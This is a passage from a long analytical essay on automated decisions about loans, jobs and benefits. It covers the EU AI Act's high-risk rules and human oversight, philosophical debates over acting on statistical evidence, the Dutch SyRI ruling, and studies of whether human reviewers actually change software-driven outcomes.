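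The draft also covers scores that a credit bureau sells to lenders, even though the bureau runs the system and the lender decides on the loan. Nobody has to prove that the score played a determining role, the question that divided German courts after the SCHUFA judgment.

Some of the boundaries are harder to defend. Under the draft, a tool that flags benefit claims for a fraud investigation is high-risk even when a case handler takes over, because the flag can lead to delay or suspension. Annex III makes an exception for tools that flag loan applications for fraud, although an applicant flagged by mistake could lose her loan just as a claimant could lose her benefit. The draft also leaves out systems that only set prices, and those used only for credit it considers inessential, such as holiday loans.

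### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system with a use on the Annex III list can still avoid the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as the wording of a manager's finished promotion report.
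- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as showing a case handler which legal provisions apply.

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, health or performance at work. Predicting from people's age whether they will repay a loan is profiling, while simply grouping them by age may not be. Systems that score credit or rank job candidates therefore stay high-risk however little weight anyone gives their output. An employer that uses a test score only to break ties has to treat the system as high-risk, just like an employer that hires the top scorers without meeting them. This makes the rule harder to evade than the American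 tests of reliance, but unlike them, it doesn't take into account how much the decision depends on the score.

The provider judges whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment, require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules. The European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, and treats connected modules as one system if they materially influence a decision together. A vendor could not split a ranking tool into one module that extracts skills, a second that compares them with the job description and a third that sorts the results, and call each module procedural.

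### A sorter, a ranker and a checker

The draft contains examples close to three tools that an employer might buy.

| Tool | Status under the draft | What would change its status |
|---|---|---|
| Sorter that files CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | Scoring CVs or marking some as "less useful" |
| Ranker that orders candidates by predicted fit | High-risk | Removing the evaluation of candidates |
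| Checker that compares finished hiring decisions with past patterns | Exempt | Profiling the recruiters or proposing new outcomes |

The sorter affects where a recruiter finds a CV but shouldn't affect what she thinks of it. Whether that holds depends on how the search orders its results. If she searches 500 CVs for "bookkeeping" and reads the first 50 results, an alphabetical list would be crude but would involve no judgement of the candidates. A list ordered by "relevance" would rank them, so the exemption should not cover it.

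Under the AI Act, a tool that appreciably influences a hiring decision, for example by producing a shortlist, is high-risk even if recruiters can override it. This would cover the tool that ranked the 500 applicants. Unlike California's privacy regulations, the Act regulates the tool's use on all 500, including the 50 whose files the recruiter read.

The checker is the most difficult case because it can lead to a changed decision. Suppose it examines 2,000 completed benefit decisions and finds 40 refusals of people whose circumstances resemble those of people the agency approved. It may show an official these 40 cases and explain the discrepancies. The official must then reconsider the evidence rather than just accept the flag. If the checker worked out its own criteria from past decisions and proposed new decisions, it would be making a fresh assessment and would lose the exemption.

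It would also lose the exemption if it evaluated the officials. The draft gives the example of a checker that looks for deviations in recruitment decisions while assessing the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling. However, the Act's preamble describes a system that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading as typically exempt. Finding that a named teacher marks unusually harshly is hard to distinguish from evaluating her performance. The draft's other examples suggest that a workable solution is to use anonymised data and keep the results out of staff appraisals.

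### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
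- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The fourth ability would have mattered most in the Australian cases. An assessor who thought the care tool's answer was clinically wrong could have replaced it, unless another law prevented her. The second ability is harder to provide by design, because warning people about automation bias doesn't necessarily make them less prone to it.

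The stop button comes from machinery, where a halted press injures nobody. The "safe state" is less clear for a system that decides about people, because stopping it protects claimants if it cancels benefits but leaves applicants without money if it approves them. A provider of benefits software could usefully meet the requirement by making the system continue existing payments and pass new claims to officials when someone presses the button.

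Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, which is the identification of people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing biometric data such as their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match or base a decision on it unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If one checker wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches, 100 out of every 1,000 get through. A second checker with the same error rate would reduce this to 10 if the two make their mistakes independently. If blurred photographs mislead both checkers in 60 of those 100 cases, 60 get through.

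This requirement is the clearest separation of inference from consequence in the Act, because a match has no effect until two people confirm it. But EU or national law can remove the requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can get someone arrested or turned away at a border.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources (SpringLex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024). The lender with 3,000 refusals a month could argue that this freedom lets it decide how many officers to employ. A regulator could answer that an officer with three minutes for each file lacks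 the necessary support, especially if the provider's instructions recommend twenty.

The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them. Deployers that use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about people must tell those people. This would address one of the problems in New York, where candidates seldom learned that software had ranked them.

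Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected and how, how they will organise human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to the authority. This could help outsiders tell whether human reviewers have any real power, which is hard to do under Article 22 of the GDPR. A lender would have to commit in writing to an oversight plan, and a regulator could later compare that plan with the officers' workload. But the lender can begin using the system without the authority's approval of the assessment.

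The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Most private employers are therefore exempt, although recruitment is on the high-risk list. A bank must assess its credit model before using it on loan applicants, but it need not assess the tool it uses to rank job applicants.

### An explanation for the person affected

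Under Article 86, a person can ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision it made about her based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

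Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so she can ask for an explanation even if an officer took part. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. A borrower may therefore have to rely on the Consumer Credit Directive, and Article 86 may be more useful to job applicants. One of the 450 could use it to learn from the company that nobody read her application because her rank was too low, but she could not use it to make someone read the application.

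The wording leaves a gap when a credit bureau scores the applicant. The right covers decisions "taken by the deployer", but under the draft guidelines the bureau can be the deployer of the scoring system, while the bank decides on the loan. The bank could then argue that it only bought a score and did not deploy the system, and the bureau could argue that it made no decision. A court could close the gap by treating the score as the bureau's decision, as the Court of Justice did under the GDPR. Until a court does so, an applicant would be wise to ask under the GDPR and the directive as well.

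The start date of the right is also uncertain. The 2026 postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a later chapter, so an applicant could argue that she already has the right. A company could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules in Article 6 apply, and the postponement covers those rules. The company's argument seems stronger.

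### A controllable system can still refuse people by itself

Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, but it does not require a person to approve each decision, except for biometric matches. A lender could satisfy the article with a system that refuses applicants automatically while a trained employee monitors it.

The Act mostly concerns overseeing a system, which is a different job from reviewing individual cases. Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications a month and its system refuses 30 per cent of them. Then a data feed fails, the system reads many incomes as zero, and the refusal rate rises to 45 per cent. A competent overseer would notice this and stop the system. She would be much less likely to notice the refusal of an applicant who missed three payments while in hospital, because it changes the monthly rate by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

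Article 22 of the GDPR, which continues to apply alongside the AI Act, therefore still governs whether the lender may refuse her automatically. The AI Act restricts consequences directly in a few places. It bans some practices outright, and it forbids the police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects for someone solely on remote biometric identification. It has no such rule for loans, jobs or benefits, and it doesn't suspend a refusal while someone looks into it.

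The two laws could support each other. A reviewer can hardly provide meaningful human intervention under the GDPR if the software doesn't show how it reached a result, and Article 14 should make this problem less common. But a company that buys a well-designed system might treat the override button as proof of human control, even if no one ever uses it.

### The 2026 postponement

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, shortly before the high-risk duties were due to apply. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the regulation postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

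The main reason was that providers lacked the technical standards they needed. The Act describes oversight in general terms, and "harmonised" standards are supposed to turn these into specifications. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rule. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

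That first standard, EN 18286, covers the provider's quality management under Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). It may help a vendor organise its testing and record-keeping, but it gives no presumption of compliance with Article 14. What counts as "effective" oversight in practice will therefore depend largely on documents that standards bodies are still writing. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, called for more openness about that work in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

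The classification guidelines are late too. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission was due to publish them by 2 February 2026, but the draft appeared on 19 May. The consultation closed in July, and the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* gives the end of the year as the Commission's target. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the duties themselves.

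Legal 500 also points out that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are not ready.

The regulation also made some substantive changes. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now have to take measures to support its development. Mondaq (2026) notes that those who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent. Providers of exempt systems must still register them, but with less information.

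Another change gives deployers of high-risk systems a legal basis, in exceptional cases and with safeguards, for using sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of such systems had this legal basis. The extension makes sense because a deployer can introduce bias into a system that its provider tested properly. If disabled applicants tend to rank between 51st and 100th, an employer whose recruiter reads the top 50 files instead of the top 100 would not consider them, and only the employer knows how many files the recruiter read.

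### Too heavy or too weak?

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has mainly gained time. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* also finds the core requirements unchanged, and advises companies to use the extra time to prepare. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that banks welcomed the delay.

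Costs support part of this criticism. If oversight, logs and assessments cost a lender 100,000 euros a year, that is less than 3 euros per refusal for the lender with 36,000 refusals a year, but 250 euros for one with 400. The smaller lender might go back to having its officers decide unaided, which may be less accurate and which the Act does not regulate. The EU has tried to reduce the burden by simplifying documentation and quality management for smaller companies. It could also have reduced the duties of deployers that give an output very little weight, but the rule on profiling prevents this.

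Other critics think the Act is too weak. The 2026 regulation removed machinery from the high-risk rules that apply directly, and the Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the EU's separate machinery law. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* gives the example of a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record of what went wrong. It argues that the people who design, manufacture and deploy such systems should be responsible, not the driver. The Act starts with the builder for the same reason, so critics can fairly ask why the EU applied that reasoning less firmly to machines that can crush people.

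The treatment of older systems may matter more for loans and jobs. A high-risk system that is on the market before 2 December 2027 falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could install a credit model in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting these requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private lenders and employers have no such deadline, so they have a reason not to improve an old model.

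A system can also escape because it is too simple. The Act covers only AI systems, which must be able to "infer" how to produce their outputs, and it excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, distinguishes five levels by how far data shape the system:

- At level 0, people write the whole rule.
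- At level 1, data set the numbers in a formula that people chose, as in ordinary logistic regression, a statistical method common in credit scoring.
- At level 2, data also select among options that people specified, such as which factors to include.
- At level 3, data determine the structure itself, as in a decision tree.
- At level 4, the system also learns its own way of representing the data, as neural networks do.

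Levels 3 and 4 fit the Act's definition well, and level 0 falls outside it. Poretschkin finds the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition confusing about levels 1 and 2. On one reading, the guidelines exclude logistic regression, so a lender's scorecard that uses it might not count as an AI system, even though credit scoring is on the high-risk list. In that case, two lenders could refuse the same applicant for the same missed payments, and only the lender with the more complex model would have to provide an overseer who could reverse the refusal.

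One reason to treat simple models more leniently is that an officer can add up the points on a scorecard herself. But a simple rule can still be wrong, and software can apply it to hundreds of thousands of people. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which divided a year's income by 26, is a level 0 system, so the Act's rules on high-risk AI would not apply to an identical scheme in Europe.

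## The view that some sound inferences justify no consequence

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that certain inferences should not lead to any consequence, even when they are very probably right. The views described so far disagree about who may act on an inference and under what rules, but they all allow someone to be denied a loan, a job or a benefit because of an accurate one. The philosophical argument for this stricter view began with courts, which have long been reluctant to hold people liable on statistics alone.

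### The gatecrasher

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 had paid. There were no tickets, so nobody could show who had paid and who had climbed the fence. If the organisers sue one spectator for the admission money, the probability that he owes it is 0.501. A civil claim normally succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true, so under that standard he should lose. Cohen found this manifestly unjust, and pointed out that the organisers could win the same case against every spectator, collecting 1,000 admissions on top of the 499 already paid.

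The problem remains when the probability is much higher than 0.501. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher 2012) uses a version in which only ten of the thousand spectators paid. A spectator called John is 99 per cent likely to have entered without paying, but most people still think a court should not hold him liable on that figure alone. Yet courts accept much weaker evidence of other kinds. If a bus injures someone, a court may rely on a witness who identifies the bus company correctly 70 per cent of the time, but usually not on the fact that the company runs 70 per cent of the local buses.

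A court that held all 1,000 spectators liable would make ten mistakes, and one that rejected every claim would make 990. Anyone who sides with John has to explain why the court should still prefer to reject every claim.

### Evidence with the right cause

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that people want evidence with a suitable causal connection to what the defendant did. In her example, a weaving taxi causes an accident at night in a town where six out of ten taxis belong to Red Cab. If a witness thought the taxi looked red, its colour may have caused him to think so. If Red Cab gave its drivers a party that evening and it turned into a drunken brawl, the party may have caused the accident. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis caused neither the witness's impression nor the accident.

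She does not object to numbers as such. If the racial make-up of a firm's staff differs sharply from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the difference and the rejection of a particular applicant, so the difference is evidence about his case.

Thomson thinks causes matter because a jury that relies on proportions alone is right only by luck. She compares it to a man who tells a friend, "I know you are going to lose that lottery", so that the friend throws away his tickets. The man may be 95 per cent likely to be right, but he has invited his friend to rely on a guarantee he doesn't have. Jurors do more than invite reliance. Their guilty verdict is both an inference and a consequence, because other officials impose the penalty once they pronounce it. Thomson's argument is still compatible with believing that John probably climbed the fence.

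### What John would have done differently

Enoch and colleagues start from a test that philosophers call sensitivity. A finding is sensitive if the court would probably not have made it had it been false. If John had paid, a camera would probably not have filmed him on the fence. But the proportion of gatecrashers would have fallen only from 990 to 989 in a thousand, and a court that relied on it would have held him liable anyway.

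Enoch and colleagues then ask why the law should care about the test they have proposed. Suppose parents must choose between two legal systems for their children to live under. One convicts only on sensitive evidence, while the other convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose the second, and they regard choosing the first as a fetish about knowledge.

Their own defence of the courts is about incentives. Suppose admission costs $20 and a court orders gatecrashers to pay $100. If the court relies on the 99 per cent figure, John pays the $100 whatever he does, so buying a ticket costs him $120 and climbing the fence costs $100. If the court relies instead on guards who catch 30 per cent of gatecrashers and wrongly accuse 1 per cent of those who paid, the expected cost is $30 for climbing and $21 for buying, so John has a reason to buy a ticket even though the guards miss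 most gatecrashers.

Enoch and colleagues therefore see no practical reason to exclude statistics where relying on them does not weaken anyone's reason to behave well. They also doubt that people even feel uneasy about using statistics for some decisions on how to allocate resources.

### The case for following the numbers

Hedden and Colyvan (2019), in *Legal Probabilism*, argue that standards of proof are best understood as probabilities. If the probabilities are well calibrated, a court that convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 95 per cent will be right about at least 95 per cent of the people it convicts. On this view, the witness to the bus accident also offers statistical evidence, since he belongs to a class of witnesses who are right 70 per cent of the time. Thomson anticipated this reply. She accepts that we may need statistics to decide how far to trust a witness,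 but holds that we are still trusting that the bus caused his belief about it. Lee-Stronach (2023), in *Just probabilities*, tries to keep both ideas by combining a probability threshold with a causal method of calculating the probability.

In *Against Legal Probabilism*, Smith attacks the argument from accuracy. In his example, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot and, according to the till, exactly one of them paid. If a court convicts one of them because the probability of guilt is 99 per cent, it must in fairness convict the others, because the evidence against each is identical. It would then have knowingly convicted an innocent person. Every legal system convicts some innocent people by mistake, but Smith thinks it is much worse to adopt a set of verdicts that must include a wrongful conviction. He accepts that his argument applies only when the court knows that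 the group includes somebody innocent. An agency that penalised everyone its software flagged would be in nearly the same position if it knew that one flag in a hundred was wrong.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who defended acting on statistics in an earlier book, argues in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (Schauer, 2021) that the gatecrasher case is not a paradox. Courts start with a particular act and ask whether the defendant committed it. If the organisers must prove who climbed the east fence at 7.42, John is one of a thousand candidates and the probability that it was him is 0.1 per cent. But John entered only once, so the organisers can specify the act as John's own entry, and the probability that he didn't pay for it is still 99 per cent. Schauer concedes that his solution leaves the bus case unsolved, because there the accident is already specified and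 only the company is unknown.

His point is stronger against a benefits agency. An agency may be almost certain that a claimant under-reported her earnings during the year without knowing in which fortnight, and the debt depends on which fortnight it was.

Refusing to act on statistics can also be unjust to the person harmed. Ross's *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* discusses workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had negligently exposed them to it. Doctors could not establish whose asbestos had caused the disease, so under the ordinary rule no employer was liable. In *Fairchild*, a 2002 case, Britain's highest court allowed such workers to recover damages from an employer that had materially increased their risk. American courts are not entirely consistent about relying on statistics. In 1980 a Michigan court held the rental company Hertz liable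 for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, on evidence that Hertz owned 90 per cent of such trucks.

Even a court willing to rely on statistics has to choose which group's statistics to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, whom US officers had caught smuggling heroin through a New York airport. Prosecutors estimated how much he had carried on seven earlier trips from the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers. But Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and figures for toll collectors would have given a very different estimate. Lenders have the same problem. An applicant who missed three payments while in hospital belongs to the group of people who missed three payments, but also to the smaller group who did so because they were ill, and the smaller group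 may repay much more reliably.

### Why may a lender do what a court may not?

Lenders routinely use group statistics to refuse applicants, and insurers use them to set premiums. A common explanation for why courts should not do the same is that their rulings involve blame. A court that rules against John declares that he cheated, while a lender that turns an applicant away says only that too many people like her default. This explanation fits criminal convictions well, and it shows why it was so wrong for Michigan's unemployment agency to infer fraud from a mismatch in wage records. It fits Cohen's rodeo less well, because the organisers only want their admission money, and Ross notes that philosophers dispute whether civil judgments involve moral blame at all. It also fails to separate courts from companies, since an insurer that rejects a claim as probably fraudulent is blaming the customer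 too.

Another explanation is coercion, since a court can have John's money seized, whereas the lender only keeps its own. But governments routinely coerce people on the basis of group statistics. They forbid all fifteen-year-olds to drive on public roads, including those who would drive carefully. They also require drivers to buy insurance, so a careful twenty-year-old has to pay a premium that reflects other twenty-year-olds' accidents.

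The most useful explanation follows from John's incentives, and it is that people should have a chance to avoid the result. A borrower can improve a score based on payment history by paying her bills on time. She can do little about a score based on her address, and German law now forbids such scores. The same idea counts against pricing insurance by sex. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ended an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums where reliable data supported it. The court relied on equal treatment and did not need to find the data wrong. Insurers could no longer charge young men more for being men, even if they were right that young men have more accidents.

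Insurance pricing also differs from the stadium case in what the probability measures. Suppose five in every hundred drivers will each cause $20,000 of damage, and nobody can predict which five. A premium of $1,000 accurately prices the risk that each of the hundred presents, including the ninety-five who never crash. A court could try something similar at the stadium by charging all 1,000 spectators 99 per cent of the $20 admission. This would raise exactly the $19,800 owed, but the ten people who had already paid would pay almost twice. Whether John owes the $20 depends on what he has already done, and the percentage measures only the court's uncertainty about that.

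A loan refusal is based on a prediction about the future, as a premium is, but it is all or nothing, as a verdict is. Lenders can sometimes charge for the risk instead. If each default loses 900, a lender would break even on applicants with a 0.88 chance of repaying by earning about 123 instead of 100 on each repaid loan, although the higher instalments might cause some of them to default. The gatecrasher argument therefore gives little reason to stop lenders from using statistics, but a better reason to stop an agency from treating a statistical flag as proof that someone has already done wrong.

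### Against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, criticise systems much closer to lending. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Their standard example is COMPAS, the reoffending score that some American courts use. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes such systems from software that applies human-written rules and from software that imitates past human judgements. Robodebt is not predictive optimisation, because it applied fixed arithmetic to past incomes.

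The most relevant of Wang and colleagues' seven objections applies even if the prediction is accurate. A court may correctly predict that a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of missing his hearing and still not know whether to jail him, send him a text message or pay his bus fare, because the model was trained to predict what people do, not how they respond to each of these measures. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) builds on this point by proposing that developers design and evaluate such a system as an intervention rather than treating prediction as an isolated task.

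The other objections mostly question whether the inference is sound:

- **The wrong target.** Developers want to predict crime but have data on arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol.
- **The wrong population.** A model trained in one place or period may fail in another.
- **Limits to prediction.** Many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. When 160 research teams tried to predict how children's lives would turn out, using thousands of facts about each family, Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 that the best models were only slightly better than a simple one with four variables.
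- **Unequal performance.** A model may serve some groups worse for reasons, such as past discrimination, that adjusting the algorithm cannot remove.
- **Contesting decisions.** A proper appeal requires staff and explanations, which use up the savings that justified the system.
- **Gaming.** People change whatever the model measures without changing what it was supposed to predict.

To find out how widely these problems occur, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight consequential applications to study closely. They found that the objections applied to all eight and that redesigning the systems would not easily avoid them. The flaws are therefore not limited to courts, but we can't estimate how common they are among all such systems, because the eight were chosen for their importance rather than at random.

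They conclude that people should presume such a system illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids the flaws. The 2024 journal version states the main thesis a little differently. It argues that these concerns cause predictive optimisation to "fail on its own terms", meaning that it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. This thesis is easier to defend, but it wouldn't count against a system that did deliver all three. Only the objection about choosing the right intervention would then remain.

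### Compared with what?

Defenders of prediction reply that somebody will predict anyway. A judge deciding bail has to guess whether the defendant will return to court, and judges guess badly. In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City records to simulate releasing defendants in order of predicted risk. They estimated that the city could have cut crime among people awaiting trial by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42 per cent fewer people without more crime. The estimated gains are large, though they are simulated and real judges may not follow the ranking.

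*When is automated decision making legitimate?* rejects the comparison between an automated system and a lone human decision maker. Organisations that decide on credit, jobs and university places usually rely on written rules, divided responsibilities and procedures for correcting mistakes rather than one person's hunch, partly because individuals are biased and hard to understand. A developer who replaces these safeguards with a model has to show that the model offers equivalent protection.

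The comparison with judges can also leave out the option of not predicting. Suppose 120 of 1,000 defendants would miss their hearings. Judges jail 200 people and prevent 50 of the missed hearings, while a model jails the same number and prevents 70. The model is clearly better than the judges. Sending everyone a reminder might prevent only 30, but without jailing anyone. A more accurate model could not settle whether preventing 40 more missed hearings is worth jailing 200 people.

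This answer is much weaker for lending, because a lender that approved everyone would soon run out of money. The same is true of a child protection agency with more reports than staff, which has to decide which family to visit first. Wang and colleagues are most persuasive where an organisation could offer help to everyone, or wait until a person has done something.

### Where the law refuses any consequence

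Two bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since 2 February 2025, come close to the view that some inferences should have no consequences. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on *social scoring* covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. A city could not use library fines and noise complaints to move a family down a nursery waiting list, even if such families were in fact less punctual. A lender may still use missed loan payments to decide on a loan, because the context is the same. The connection between inference and consequence makes the score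 unlawful, since the same data might be harmless if the library used it.

The ban on predicting crime goes further, because it covers the inference itself. Nobody may use an AI system to assess, solely from a person's profile or personality, the risk that he will commit a criminal offence. The Act's preamble bases this on the presumption of innocence and says that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. It lists nationality, place of residence, number of children, debts and type of car among the characteristics that are not enough to judge someone on.

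The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". This condition closely resembles Thomson's demand. The police may not use software that picks a man out because of his age, address and debts, however well it predicts, but they may use software to help assess what he did if a camera has filmed him carrying stolen bicycles. The word "solely" narrows the ban, as it narrows Article 22 of the GDPR. The Act allows tools that base their assessment of the risk of reoffending on more than profiling, though it treats them as high-risk, so a developer may escape the ban by adding a person's criminal record.

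On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped the Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication), holding that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. SyRI let authorities combine data on such things as work, taxes, benefits, debts and housing to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A flag meant only that a person was worth investigating, and officials had to look into the case before they could impose a penalty. The court found that a flag significantly affected a person's private life even without a penalty. The authorities could keep flags in a register for up to two years, and did not tell people that they were in it.

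The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, partly to keep fraudsters from adapting to them, so the judges could not check whether the model worked or discriminated. They saw a particular danger of discrimination because the authorities had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The government did not appeal.

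SyRI therefore lost because nobody outside the government could tell whether its inferences were sound, and a more open system might have survived. The case still raises a problem for the compromise that statistics may justify an investigation but never a penalty. The compromise seems right at the stadium. If tickets exist, a guard who knows that 99 per cent of the crowd climbed the fence can reasonably ask John to show his. But the guard asks everyone, John knows that he is being asked, and a ticket settles the matter in seconds. SyRI checked only certain districts, and a family living in one of them did not know it was being checked and had no quick way to clear itself.

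## Do human reviewers change the result?

Most of the laws described so far rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. The GDPR treats a decision differently if a person takes a real part in it, California requires someone to corroborate certain dismissals, and the EU's AI Act requires an overseer who can reverse an output. These rules protect people only if reviewers sometimes disagree with the software, and do so in the right cases. Researchers have tested whether job recruiters, bankers, caseworkers and judges do this, with very different results.

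### Measuring influence

Anna and Ben are loan officers whose records look identical. Each agrees with the lender's system in 95 of 100 cases. Anna reads every file and makes up her own mind, and she usually reaches the same answer because the system is good. When Ben sees the recommendation "refuse", he clicks to accept it without reading the file.

The lender can tell them apart by changing the output without changing the file. It takes 100 old applications, randomly labels half of them "refuse" and half "accept", and gives them to some of its officers. Other officers get the same files with the labels swapped. *Influence* is the refusal rate for files labelled "refuse" minus the refusal rate for the same files labelled "accept". The lender has already decided these applications, so a false label harms no applicant.

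| | Officers like Anna | Officers like Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system in ordinary work | 95% | 95% |
| Refusals when the label is "refuse" | 52% | 96% |
| Refusals when the label is "accept" | 48% | 6% |
| Influence | 4 points | 90 points |

Officers like Ben refuse 6 files in 100 and accept 4 in 100 under either label. The label settles the other 90. (If an officer sometimes does the opposite of what the system recommends, influence is the share of files on which she follows the label minus the share on which she defies it.)

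An agreement rate can't show whether human reviewers change the result. An officer who approves everyone without opening a file agrees 95 per cent of the time with a system that refuses 5 per cent of applicants, although the system has no influence on her. Two people who each refuse 30 per cent of applicants at random will agree 58 per cent of the time. The override rate has the same defect, because it is 100 per cent minus the agreement rate. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that the override rate also doesn't show whether the overrides were right, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the rates.

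A judge's decisions can often match software recommendations even when seeing them has little influence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly chose the bail hearings in which the judge saw a software recommendation either to demand cash bail or to release the person without a deposit. The decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9 per cent when the judge did not, according to counts in an earlier version of the paper. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The judge demanded cash in about 25 per cent of cases either way, so any effect was more on which people had to pay than on how many.

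If the system is right more often than the officers, those who ignore it will make more mistakes, so low influence is not a goal in itself. A good reviewer follows the system only when it is right. To measure how well reviewers do this, a lender needs files for which somebody has established the right answer.

### Biased recommendations in hiring

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran an experiment close to the test with swapped labels. They asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Participants had four minutes per round to pick three of five CVs. Two belonged to white men, two to equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and one to somebody unqualified. The researchers signalled race through names and student associations, and they simulated the AI recommendations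 to control the bias.

With no recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants favoured white candidates for the well-paid jobs about half the time. When the software recommended only the white candidates for these jobs, an estimated 90.4 per cent of shortlists had a white majority. When it recommended only the non-white candidates, 9.3 per cent did. With milder bias, at a level the researchers had measured in real language models, the share was 75 per cent when the software favoured white candidates and 25 per cent when it favoured non-white candidates.

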